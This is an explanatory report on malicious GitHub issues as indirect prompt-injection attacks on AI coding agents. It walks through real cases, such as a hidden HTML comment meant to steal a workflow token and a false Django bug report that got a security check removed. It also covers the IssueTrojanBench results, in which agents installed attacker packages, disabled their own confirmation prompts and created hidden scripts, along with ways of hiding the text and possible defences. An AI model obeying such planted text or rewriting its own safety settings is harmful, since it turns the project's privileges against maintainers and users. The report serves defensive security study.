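# Malicious issue text as an attack on AI coding agents, and which guardrails stop it

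## How text in an issue becomes an instruction to a coding agent

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a task, edits a software project's files and runs commands to test the result. Many of its tasks arrive as issues, which are bug reports, feature requests or other pieces of work posted in a project's tracker. On GitHub, the code-hosting site at the centre of most research on this subject, a stranger to the project can post an issue. An attacker can use this access to post a malicious issue, whose text is meant to make an agent act against the project or the agent's own user, for instance by revealing a password or adding a flaw to the code.

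Security researchers class most such attacks as indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The attacker posts a bug report and waits for the victim's agent to read it, without ever typing anything into the agent himself.

### Who writes issues, and which agents read them

According to GitHub's help page *Creating an issue*, people with read access can open an issue in any project that has issues turned on. Everyone can read a public project, so in practice anyone with an account can open an issue there. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to limit new issues to collaborators with write access (GitHub, 2026), and in August GitHub's *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions* (2026) extended this exception to helpers who sort issues. The setting is off by default, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub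 Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) points out, and GitHub built it to spare maintainers from spam, not to protect agents. Turning it on also blocks first bug reports from outsiders, which are often the most useful thing those outsiders will ever contribute.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes four classes of agent. Triage agents label new issues, look for duplicates and set priorities. Code review agents comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval, and sometimes approve them. Continuous-integration (CI) agents run inside the automated jobs that build and test a project, and have access to a command shell and often to the job's passwords and keys. Coding agents in the narrow sense take an issue and write the requested change.

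Some of these agents are much more exposed than others. A triage agent typically starts automatically when someone opens an issue, so it reads whatever anyone posts, usually before a human does. A coding agent more often reads an issue that a person has chosen for it. Review agents mostly read pull requests, though Nakibly and Babo found one attacker who addressed a review agent in an issue.

### From posting to effect

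In July 2026, someone posted a malicious issue, #28575, to google-gemini/gemini-cli, the project behind Google's command-line coding agent. Nakibly and Babo found it in a census of GitHub that identified roughly one such attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments.

**Posting.** On GitHub, the issue looked like an ordinary report that the program crashed on startup when an API key contained special characters. Its raw text also included a comment that GitHub doesn't display, addressed to the project's own duplicate-detection agent and written as a maintenance procedure. The comment was meant to steal the workflow's access token, the credential an automated job uses to act on the repository. It told the agent to use its shell to copy the token to a place where a later step might publish it, under a name that looked like the agent's normal output. The comment also named the agent's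 real shell tool. Such names appear only in a project's workflow definitions, so Nakibly and Babo infer that the attacker had read them first.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a project's workflows when someone opens an issue. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat this trigger as a separate point of control, because an outsider who can both supply the text and start the run doesn't need a maintainer to do anything. They examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the reusable components developers use to build workflows, and only 21 had an explicit setting for who may invoke them.

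Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of the issue-labelling workflow in openai/codex, the project for OpenAI's coding agent, to show how a workflow assembles an agent's input. The maintainers wrote a short prompt that asks the model to choose labels, with placeholders for the issue's title and body. When the workflow runs, GitHub Actions replaces the placeholders with whatever the stranger who opened the issue typed. The model then receives the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's text as a single passage. An agent that receives raw text this way also receives any parts that are hidden from people reading the page.

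The model acts by making a tool call, a structured request such as a command to run or a label to add. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request. Until then, the attacker has only influenced text. In #28575, the attacker was hoping for a shell command.

The command runs with the workflow's permissions. Wang and colleagues distinguish two routes. In Prompt-to-Agent, the planted text steers the agent's use of its own tools. In Prompt-to-Script, it steers the agent's answer, which a later script in the workflow acts on without checking. The Codex labeller has both routes, the second because another job takes the labels from the model's reply and applies them. An agent with no dangerous tools can therefore still do damage if something downstream acts on what it writes. The attack in #28575 needed both a shell call and a later step that printed the result.

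Nakibly and Babo document only an attempted theft here, because their census records what people posted and not what the live agents did with it. Pillar Security, a security company, separately claims that the same project's triage agent could be taken over through a public issue.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent starts work when a person assigns it an issue, rather than through an automatic trigger, and only users with write access can do this. Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any extra instructions from the person assigning it. It does not see comments added later. The agent then studies the repository, plans the work and changes code on a branch, which GitHub expects the user to review. GitHub says it withholds comments by people without write access and removes HTML comments before Copilot reads anything, so the hidden part of #28575 should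 not reach the agent by this route. Copilot still reads the visible body of a stranger's issue, because that text describes the task.

An issue does not always have to be assigned to the agent either. The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw, since patched by Microsoft, in which Copilot automatically processed issue text inside a developer's cloud workspace.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes its input as a sequence of text tokens, which are words or fragments of words and are unrelated to access tokens. The maintainers' prompt, the issue's title and the concealed comment all go into the same sequence. The model computes what is likely to come next from that whole sequence, so the stranger's words influence its output throughout.

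In SQL injection, an older attack that engineers did manage to fix, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never executes the entry, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation. Developers can mark the issue text as untrusted, and model makers can train the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything it finds in data, but in his view both measures try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. That forecast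 is arguable, but what follows depends only on the narrower claim that current models enforce no hard boundary inside the prompt.

Coding agents are harder to protect because their job includes following instructions from strangers. A labelling agent could in principle treat the whole issue as data, since its instructions come entirely from the maintainers. But if a stranger requests that a function return an empty list instead of crashing, the coding agent is supposed to make that change. So even a model that perfectly separated the maintainers' words from the stranger's would still have to work out which of the stranger's requests are part of the job.

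### Borrowed authority

Malicious issue text is dangerous mainly because the agent usually works with someone else's permissions, which go beyond those of the person who wrote the issue. According to Nakibly and Babo, agents on GitHub frequently have access tokens that can write to the repository, a shell on the machine that runs the workflow, and the workflow's secrets. An outsider has none of these and can only submit text.

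Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with privileges (the deputy) acts for someone who lacks them because it fails to recognize whom it is acting for. Nakibly and Babo illustrate the problem by comparing issues with READMEs, the introductory documents at the front of a repository. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README harms visitors and requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. Issues reverse these roles, because anyone can write one and the maintainers' own agents read it. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports the same arrangement outside GitHub, in Microsoft's Azure DevOps, where the agent uses the individual developer's permissions.

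Programmers can repair a classic confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the check would have to happen inside the same process that mixes the requests together. He suggests estimating the potential damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That would be a nuisance if the agent can only add labels, but if it has a shell and a token that can publish releases, the attacker could put compromised software on the machines of everyone who installs the project.

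### Where the text sits, and what its author wants

The body of the issue is the main channel. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in issues and pull requests, 39 were in issues, typically at the end of a believable report. The title usually enters the prompt with the body, as in the Codex labeller. Comments could also carry an attack; the census found none there, but its coverage of comments was limited. Linked pages matter only if the agent can fetch them, which is one reason to restrict an agent's internet access, as GitHub does with Copilot. IT Brief UK reports that GitHub's structured issue forms now accept file uploads, but an uploaded file can affect an agent only if the harness opens it.

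Any of the written channels can carry hidden text, which is missing from the page a person sees but present in the raw text that most agents receive. The most common form is the HTML comment, which GitHub never displays. Writers can also use invisible Unicode characters, formulas coloured to match the page, or styling that hides an element. GitHub strips this styling, but some other sites that show the same document do not. Nakibly and Babo searched issues for HTML comments only, but they searched READMEs for all four techniques. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained text aimed at AI agents, 105 used HTML comments, so the issue search probably missed little.

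Attackers hide text in an issue to keep the maintainer from seeing it. Hiding the text doesn't make a model more likely to obey it, and an attacker who expects no human to read the issue doesn't need to hide it. Hidden text is also weak evidence of an attack. Excluding routine markers left by bots, about 3.4% of the 142.7 million items in the census contained hidden text, and most of it was innocent, such as the guidance that projects put in their issue templates.

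Of the 43 attacks in the census, 19 tried to steal secrets, the most common aim. Another 16 tried to put the agent to work on an unrelated task. Eleven of those were copies of one bait issue, posted by a single account to get any agent working on it to star and follow the account's repositories. The remaining eight tried to forge a verdict. In microsoft/agent-framework, for example, someone added a false note to a report saying it had already passed review, to deceive the classifier that decides whether an issue gets through the project's gate.

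Attackers often run code or change configuration to reach one of these goals, but either can also be the goal itself. *CodeIPI*, Inspect Evals' April 2026 test of coding agents, counts them separately. Of its 35 attacks, 15 try to extract data, 10 try to execute code, and 10 try to change files such as dependency lists or start-up scripts so that the change keeps working after the agent has finished. An attacker may also want to put a flaw in the product and exploit it later in every copy that users install.

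### Three kinds of malicious issue

The simplest kind of attack contains an instruction unrelated to the task. Every attack in CodeIPI is of this kind. Each pairs a real bug, with a real test to pass, with an instruction planted in the issue text, a code comment, the README or a configuration file, and an agent can fix the bug while ignoring the planted instruction. Issue #28575 is another example. Checking whether two reports about API keys are duplicates doesn't require touching an access token, and a model or a filter could detect that mismatch.

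In the second kind, the harmful step is part of what the issue asks for. Nakibly and Babo found an example in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One user requested a command that would award him a million points each time it ran, and asked for that part to be hidden from reviewers. Adding a command is the agent's task, and awarding points is normal for a game command. The request for secrecy reveals the attack, and without it, it is not obvious what the agent should have objected to.

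The third kind is a false bug report that leads an agent doing ordinary repair work to write an insecure patch. It need not contain any instruction unrelated to the task. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) created one for *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*. It targeted Django, a widely used web framework whose developers had fixed a publicly catalogued vulnerability by adding a check on malformed HTML. They falsely complained that the check was rejecting legitimate pages and asked for its removal. SWE-agent, a research system for automated repair, removed the check, which brought the vulnerability back. The report resembled real ones, since security fixes do sometimes break things for users, who complain in this tone. Calling this prompt injection stretches the term, because the agent correctly understood the request and the deception was in the reasons given for it.

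### Three layers of defence

A defence can sit in the model, in the harness, or in the project and platform around them.

A model-level guardrail is the model's trained tendency to recognise and decline harmful instructions. It acts only while the model is deciding what to do, so it cannot keep text out of the prompt or affect a tool call once the model has issued it.

An agent-level guardrail is a protection that the harness supplies. Some guardrails act before the model reads the issue text, for example by marking it as untrusted. Others act after the model requests a command but before the command runs. An approval prompt asks a person to approve the command, and a sandbox limits what the command can reach.

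Workflow controls are limits that the project or the platform sets on triggers, inputs, access tokens, secrets and permitted outputs. They too act on both sides of the model's decision, determining who can start the agent and whose words it receives, then what its credentials allow and who must approve the result. Copilot's cloud agent has both kinds of limit. GitHub filters its input, as described above, lets it push to only one branch, and requires a human to review and merge its work. The line between harness and platform is blurry in a product like this because GitHub builds both. It is clearer when a project runs one company's agent inside another company's automation service.

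A separate model that screens reports belongs with the outer layers because it runs before the agent sees them. It doesn't fit there neatly, though, because it is also a language model reading a stranger's text, and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

Any layer of defence could have stopped the attack in #28575. A filter could have removed the hidden comment, the model could have refused to follow it, or the workflow could have run its duplicate-detection agent without the shell that the planted instruction needed. The Django report is much harder to stop because it has no hidden text to remove, and the agent can comply without a secret or a forbidden tool. It needs only permission to edit a source file, which its job requires. The remaining defences are the model's judgement and any checks on the resulting patch. In the demonstration by Przymus and colleagues, the screening model ahead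 of the agent let the report through, and Copilot's automated review and CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of flaw, both failed to flag the patch.

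## What IssueTrojanBench found when it gave malicious issues to three coding agents

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) gave malicious issues to three commercial coding agents and counted how often each one carried out the attacker's request. The agents were Cursor, an AI code editor; Claude Code, from Anthropic; and Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. The attack succeeded in 66.5% of runs. They also ran the same language models inside different agents, so their results offer evidence on whether the model or the harness, the software around the model, blocked the remaining third of attacks.

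### Four attacks on six bug reports

IssueTrojanBench took six legitimate issues from two open-source Python projects, SymPy (for symbolic mathematics) and requests (for fetching web pages). It combined each issue with four attacks.

In the package attack, the issue tells the agent to install an attacker-controlled package whose name sounds like part of the project. The configuration attack has the agent edit files of standing instructions for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, so that the agent stops asking for confirmation. The persistence attack has it create a hidden script, disguised as a testing tool, that contacts the attacker's server. In the resource attack, a supposed diagnostic script starts 10,000 or more threads, which can slow or crash the machine.

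The IssueTrojanBench attacks, unlike the planted instructions in CodeIPI, present the harmful step as part of the repair, such as a missing dependency or a validation step. They resemble the Discord user's request for a million points more than the hidden comment in #28575.

Each attack reached the agent through one of six channels: the issue body, an issue comment, a PDF, an external website, a comment in the source code, or an image's alt-text (a written description for people who can't see the image). In *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, a post for users of OpenAI's Codex, Vaughan (2026) reports that the researchers also moved the malicious text to the top, middle or bottom, put it in capitals, shrank it to one-point type, hid it in white-on-white text or HTML comments, and translated it into Mandarin.

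IssueTrojanBench combines six issues with four attacks to make 24 malicious requests. Sending each request through six channels gives 144 versions, and changes in presentation bring the total to 696. The researchers ran all 696 in six pairings of agent and model, for 4,176 runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

### What the agents did

Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the study, *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, reports 2,776 unsafe actions. Success rates varied widely among the four attacks. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, reports 96.6% for package installation, 84.7% for configuration changes, 59.8% for persistent scripts and 24.9% for resource exhaustion.

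The package figure, 96.6%, is the highest and the hardest to interpret as disobedience. Coding agents routinely install dependencies, and a request to install one can look normal. The agent would have to inspect the package or compare it with the project's declared dependencies to have grounds for suspicion. The figure mostly measures how rarely these agents balked at installing an unfamiliar package described as necessary in an issue.

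That excuse is weaker for the configuration attack, because an agent can see that it is about to switch off its own confirmation prompts. The attack also has a longer reach than a single bad command. In a September post, Vaughan points out that projects keep their safety rules in these instruction files, so an agent that can rewrite them can weaken the rules for every later session. A maintainer who then starts a new session on a harmless issue would still be using the attacker's settings.

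GPT-5.3 Codex performed the unsafe action in 84.8% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 73.6% and Sonnet 4.6 in 41.1%. Singh and colleagues describe Sonnet as "more selective" and credit it with blocking high-impact actions. The breakdown partly supports them. Sonnet never created a persistent script or exhausted the machine's resources, but it usually installed the package and usually changed the configuration. Disabling an agent's approval prompts also seems high-impact, even if the effects come later.

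Attacks through each of the five text channels succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for alt-text. Hidden text worked as well as visible text. A filter that searches for tiny type or invisible comments would miss a malicious request written openly into a believable bug report.

### The same model in different agents

Codex Desktop averaged 79.2%, Cursor 66.5% and Claude Code 41.1%. The agents ran different models, so these averages are not a ranking of the products themselves. Working out how much the agents contributed requires knowing which models each one ran, and published accounts conflict on this.

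Vaughan's September post lists two GPT models for Cursor, and both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for Claude Code. On those pairings Cursor should average about 79% and Claude Code about 57%, unless the models behaved very differently from one agent to the next. The reported averages are far from both. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), written by a company that sells code review, instead gives a result for Cursor running Sonnet 4.6. That points to an arrangement in which Codex Desktop ran the two GPT models, Cursor ran all three models, and Claude Code ran only Sonnet. If each model also scores the same in every agent, the averages come out right:

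- Codex Desktop: (84.8 + 73.6) / 2 = 79.2
- Cursor: (84.8 + 73.6 + 41.1) / 3 = 66.5
- Claude Code: 41.1

This makes six pairings. Cursor's average equals the overall result because each model appears once in Cursor and twice in the whole study, so both averages give the three models equal weight.

The averages alone don't show that each model performed the same in Codex Desktop and Cursor, because GPT-5.3 Codex could have done worse in Codex Desktop and GPT-5.4 better by the same amount. But Hyrax reports 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex in Cursor, and Vaughan reports the same figure for it in Codex Desktop. If both took these figures from the study and didn't fill them in from the model's overall rate, then each model did perform the same in both agents.

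Moving a model to another company's harness did not change its number of unsafe actions. GPT-5.3 Codex performed 590 in each of its two agents, GPT-5.4 performed 512 in each and Sonnet 286. Each pairing had 696 runs, so a single run changes the rate by 0.14 percentage points, and two rates that agree to a tenth of a point must come from the same number of unsafe actions.

So the difference between Claude Code and Codex Desktop comes from the difference between Sonnet and the GPT models. Cursor resisted the malicious issues as well as Claude Code when it ran Sonnet, and as poorly as Codex Desktop when it ran GPT-5.3 Codex.

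A harness may affect a model's judgement. It supplies much of the prompt and determines which tools are available, and either could plausibly change which instructions the model follows. An August post by Vaughan cites work by Bagmar and Saraf on malicious set-up instructions, in which the same model detected an attack in one harness but installed the package in another.

*IssueTrojanBench* also compares the models unevenly, because only Cursor ran all three. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which studies attacks hidden in the reusable instruction packages that users add to agents, is better designed for this question because it runs Sonnet 4.6, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 in both Claude Code and OpenHands, another agent framework. Its results show that models can differ widely within a single agent. In one agent, MiniMax-M2.5 directly executed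 13.3% of the attacks, 5.7 times Sonnet's rate.

### Seventy-two decisions behind 4,176 runs

The published percentages have a simpler structure than you might expect from 4,176 runs. Suppose a model's response to a malicious request depended only on the request, not on the agent, text channel or presentation. Leaving alt-text aside for now, each of the three models would then make one decision about each of the 24 requests, or 72 decisions in all.

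The figures fit that assumption exactly. The table shows how many of the six requests in each attack each model executed when the request arrived as text, as inferred from the published rates.

| Model | Package | Configuration | Persistent script | Resource exhaustion | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

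The totals only work if 26 of each request's 29 versions arrived as text and three as alt-text. The results for persistent scripts fit this split. Both GPT models executed all six requests and Sonnet executed none, which makes 12 successful pairs of model and request. Each pair had 26 text versions and ran in two agents, so there should be 12 × 26 × 2 = 624 successful runs. That is 59.8% of the category's 1,044 runs, which matches the published rate.

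Reproducing the alt-text rate requires one more assumption, that alt-text worked only for package installation and only on the GPT models. That gives 12 successes in 72 decisions, or 16.7%, which again matches the published rate. The assumption also fits a detail in Vaughan's account that wasn't used to build the table, that GPT-5.3 Codex complied with every package request. The text and alt-text runs add up to 2,704 + 72 = 2,776, the total in Promptfoo's entry.

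The same reconstruction explains why Sonnet's overall rate, 41.1%, differs from the 38.2% average of the rates Vaughan gives for the four attacks (83.3%, 69.4%, zero and zero). The overall rate and the per-attack rates seem to have different denominators. Before any change of presentation, each attack has 36 versions, one for each of six issues in each of six channels. Sonnet installed the package for all six issues through all five text channels, which is 30 of 36, or 83.3%. It changed the configuration for five issues through the same five channels, which is 25 of 36, or 69.4%.

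Alt-text makes up a sixth of those unaltered versions but only about a tenth of the full 696. Sonnet refused everything in alt-text, so its rate is lower on the unaltered versions. Over all 696, its package rate would be 89.7% and its configuration rate 74.7%, and with the two zeros these do average 41.1%. These larger figures are the ones to compare with the category rates for all models, such as the 96.6%.

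Some differences between models depend on only a few requests. The 11-point gap between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 comes entirely from three resource-exhaustion requests, which the older model executed and the newer one refused. The older model executed four of the six requests of this type, and the newer one executed one. If both models were equally willing to execute them, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Chance is a poor explanation, however, for Sonnet refusing all six persistence requests while both GPT models accepted all six. But those six requests cover only one type of attack and were written by one group of researchers, so results might differ with other hidden scripts.

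The uniformity is a little strange. Language models' output is normally somewhat random, so a borderline request would probably succeed in some runs and fail in others. The totals show no such variation in any of the 72 cases, although each covers 52 text runs in two agents. The models' decisions may have been that stable, or the runs within a group may not have been independent, for some reason that can't be seen in the totals. Either way, the large number of runs adds much less certainty than it appears to. The runs are good evidence that capital letters and small type don't matter on these 24 requests, but weak evidence of how the models would treat other requests.

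### Who blocked the other 1,400 runs

In the August post, Vaughan reports that Singh and colleagues attributed 1,160 of the 1,400 blocked runs (82.9%) to explicit refusal by the model and the other 240 (17.1%) to distrust of the source, mainly alt-text. They attributed none to an independent limit in the harness.

The reconstruction also accounts for this split. In 20 cases, a model refused a request in every form. Each case covers 29 versions in two agents, which makes 1,160 runs. In another 40 cases, a model executed the request as text but refused it as alt-text. With three alt-text versions in two agents, those cases make 240 runs. However the researchers sorted the runs, "explicit refusal" seems to describe requests that a model wouldn't carry out from any source, and "distrust of the source" those that it would carry out from a bug report but not from an image description.

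Accounts of the study disagree about which layer was responsible for the 240 blocks. Hyrax credits the agent framework, but says it blocked them only because the model had already classified alt-text as low-authority. Vaughan attributes the blocks to the model, but suggests elsewhere in the same post that image processing often strips or shortens alt-text before it reaches the model. If stripping were the reason, the software around the model would be responsible.

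It is more likely that the models judged each request together with its source than that software stripped out the alt-text before they saw it. That would explain why the GPT models accepted an ordinary-looking installation from alt-text but not a change to their own settings. If the reconstruction is right, they installed packages named in alt-text for all six issues, so the text must have reached them, and they refused only the other three attacks. Software that removed alt-text would have removed all four. Sonnet refused everything in alt-text, but it did so in Cursor as well as in Claude Code, and Cursor had evidently passed the same text to the GPT models.

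This agrees with IssueTrojanBench's summary, which attributes rejection "almost entirely" to the language models. Hyrax also wrongly blames the low alt-text rate on Sonnet's caution. By the same calculation, the GPT models account for 174 of the 240 blocks and Sonnet for 66. Sonnet has fewer because it had already refused so much regardless of form.

### What the harness could have stopped

The harness was tested only in the 2,776 runs where the model went ahead with the attacker's action, and it prevented none of those actions. In the other 1,400 runs, the model declined before any dangerous tool call reached the harness, so those runs don't count as harness failures, even though the harness contributed 0% of the rejections.

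Accounts of the study are vague about the agents' settings, so it is unclear whether the controls failed or were never switched on. The abstract describes the agents as "as-deployed", and Vaughan says they ran in autonomous execution mode. That usually means an agent runs commands without waiting for a person to approve them. If the study used the term this way, there were no approval prompts to block the attacks.

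It is less clear whether the sandbox was active, because Vaughan's posts seem to conflict. In July, Vaughan wrote that Codex Desktop lacked the operating-system-enforced isolation that the command-line version of Codex applies by default, and that the 66.5% figure describes agents without that kind of isolation. In September, he wrote that Codex Desktop's sandbox mode and approval policy intercepted none of the attacks, which suggests that both were active. If the July account is right, the September statement is true but doesn't show whether that isolation would have stopped the attacks.

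All three agents edited files that govern agent behaviour, so none of them can have kept those files reliably read-only. At least Codex Desktop and Cursor also let the model create hidden scripts. Both results could have happened without a breach of the sandbox, because a typical coding sandbox lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder, where many of these files sit.

Whether the agents had network access is harder to infer. Installing a package normally requires downloading it, so the 96.6% success rate suggests that the network was open. However, Vaughan describes the packages as fabricated. If the researchers counted the installation command as the unsafe action, an agent with no connection could be scored as compromised even though the installation failed. In that case, a network block could have protected the user without lowering the measured success rate.

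The safest reading is that the harnesses, as the researchers ran them, let through whatever actions the model attempted. That is already a serious problem for anyone who runs these agents unattended with similar settings. But it doesn't show that the same actions would have got past protected configuration files or a closed network. In the July post, Vaughan expects a properly configured command-line Codex to do much better, but admits that no independent benchmark has tested this.

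### Marking the issue as untrusted

Singh and colleagues deliberately tested one harness-level defence, spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data rather than instructions. In the version they tested, the harness puts boundary markers around the untrusted content and passes everything to the model. It doesn't remove any text or limit the model's tools, so the defence works only if the model acts on the markers.

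Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, quotes the researchers as saying that the spotlighting markers "failed to stop payload execution", and the September post says this held in every configuration they tested. The abstract makes the milder claim that the markers gave "limited additional protection". These accounts don't give success rates with and without the markers, so a small benefit remains possible. Vaughan also mentions earlier work in which spotlighting did better, reducing compliance without eliminating it.

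The technique suits coding agents poorly because they take their task from the stranger's text. The markers enclose both the description of what to fix and any attack, without distinguishing between them. If the attacker has presented a package as necessary for the fix, knowing that a stranger wrote the issue doesn't help the agent judge whether the package is safe, because strangers also write most of the honest issues.

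The alt-text results show that the source of a request can affect whether these models follow it. A GPT model that would edit its configuration when the request came from an issue comment refused when the same request came from an image description. One possible explanation is that developers routinely put real requests in issues and comments but hardly ever in alt-text, so the model already treats a task in an image description as suspicious. Spotlighting tries to make the model equally suspicious of a channel where tasks normally arrive. If that is the difficulty, a clearer marker probably wouldn't help much, but one that separated the maintainer's words from a stranger's within the same issue might.

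### How far the numbers carry

Promptfoo warns against treating 66.5% as the success rate for real malicious issues, as proof of a current vulnerability in the products, or as a way to rank their makers. The study covers six issues from two Python projects and the versions of the agents that the researchers ran. Promptfoo's entry lists no independent reproduction of the results.

The headline figure also depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Each of the four makes up a quarter of the runs, regardless of how often attackers use it. Without the resource-exhaustion runs, the figure would be 80%. If all six channels had equal weight, with alt-text counting for a full sixth, it would be 63%. None of the four attacks is a simple request for a password or key, though obtaining one was the most common aim among the attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed on GitHub. The rates for individual attacks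 are more useful than the average because a project can look at the rate for the harm it has most reason to fear.

*IssueTrojanBench* also used a single prompt to represent the developer giving the agent its task. A developer who asks the agent to fix a particular error and touch nothing else gives it a reason to leave the configuration alone, whereas asking it to do whatever the issue says gives it a reason to comply. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) studies how the user's request changes an agent's vulnerability to text planted in a repository.

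The success rate also doesn't distinguish a good refusal from an unhelpful one. An agent that rejected every issue would score zero, the best possible score. In CodeIPI, Inspect Evals also scores whether the agent completed the real task and whether it detected the attack. If Sonnet 4.6 refused to create the hidden script and then fixed the bug, a maintainer could leave it running on incoming issues. But if it abandoned the issue, an attacker could stop it from repairing a bug by adding a suspicious request to the report.

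The tested models have also dated quickly. Vaughan reported in mid-August that OpenAI would retire GPT-5.4 from Codex at the end of the month and move its users to the GPT-5.6 family. *IssueTrojanBench* doesn't cover that family or the later GPT-6 Astra. Its rates for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 can't be assumed to apply to the newer models, especially since the two older models already differed from each other on resource exhaustion.

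## The case for relying on the model to refuse

Every failed attack in IssueTrojanBench failed because the model refused it. This suggests protecting coding agents by training models to refuse more malicious requests and then relying on them to do so.

### Judging a request in context

A fixed rule can block an action based on its form, such as a command, file path or network address, but it has to allow anything that looks like normal work. The Discord user who wanted a game command worth a million points was asking for a small edit to an ordinary source file, which a sandbox would allow. A model can detect from the request that the edit benefits one person, who wants it hidden from reviewers. The false Django report is harder to detect, but there too the patch is harmful only because of what the deleted check was for, and a person or a model has to read the code to find that out.

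OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues that a well-aligned model should know that some actions are inappropriate even when nothing blocks them. To test this, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and left an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which was outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the equipment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Nobody had planted an instruction, so this tested restraint, not resistance to injection, and OpenAI calls it limited evidence about other tasks. Still, Astra kept to a limit that nothing enforced, and a defence against unforeseen attacks needs that restraint.

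A model's trained resistance also carries over from one agent to another. A volunteer who connects the model to a home-made triage script gets that resistance without configuring anything, whereas a sandbox protects only the product that includes it. IssueTrojanBench supports this, since each model performed the same number of unsafe actions in every agent that ran it. In the tests in *Beyond the Payload*, however, more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in Codex than in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so a model's resistance may be weaker in some agents than in others.

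Relying on the model to refuse also keeps the agent useful, because if the model refuses only the harmful step, the agent can keep its shell and write access for everything else. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Opus 5's score for resisting prompt injection excited him more than any of its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How developers train resistance

AI companies train models to rank instructions by their source. In training examples where instructions conflict, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in a web page, file or tool result has no authority of its own. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy, and it classes planted text as an indirect attack when following the text would take the agent beyond what the user asked for.

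The ranking can't settle every case for a coding agent, because the agent's task comes from the stranger's text. Attacks through outside content also seem harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 against attacks made directly through chat and higher rates against those made through tools and external content.

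A model can learn the ranking and still follow a malicious instruction whose wording is new to it. OpenAI therefore uses adversarial training, in which the model trains to resist malicious instructions written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI aims to find the model's weaknesses before real attackers do, and to keep searching as the model improves.

Reinforcement learning can use such attacks as training exercises. The model receives a task, such as repairing a bug, in an environment where a file or message contains a planted instruction. It attempts the task, and a grader checks whether the repair works and whether the model carried out the planted action. Runs that pass both checks earn a reward, and training makes the behaviour in those runs more likely. Both checks are needed because a model rewarded only for avoiding the planted action could succeed by doing nothing, while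 one rewarded only for the repair would learn nothing about the injection. OpenAI similarly describes the aim of its own training as strengthening resistance while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks.

A model trained this way may learn the habits of its training attacker and stay weak against others. OpenAI checked for this in its tests of jailbreaks, in which the user is the one seeking harmful help. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in training, and Astra refused at high rates. The injection results are less reassuring. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, which cuts failures by a factor of 18, but it measured this with GPT-Red's own evaluations, and a model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained on.

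### What the developers report

The outside test that developers cite most comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents and turns selected attacks into a benchmark. A paper on one such competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

Gray Swan tried 1,810 of these attacks on Astra in coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had its extra safeguards switched on, so the 8.5% applies to the model and those safeguards together.

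Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark: attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

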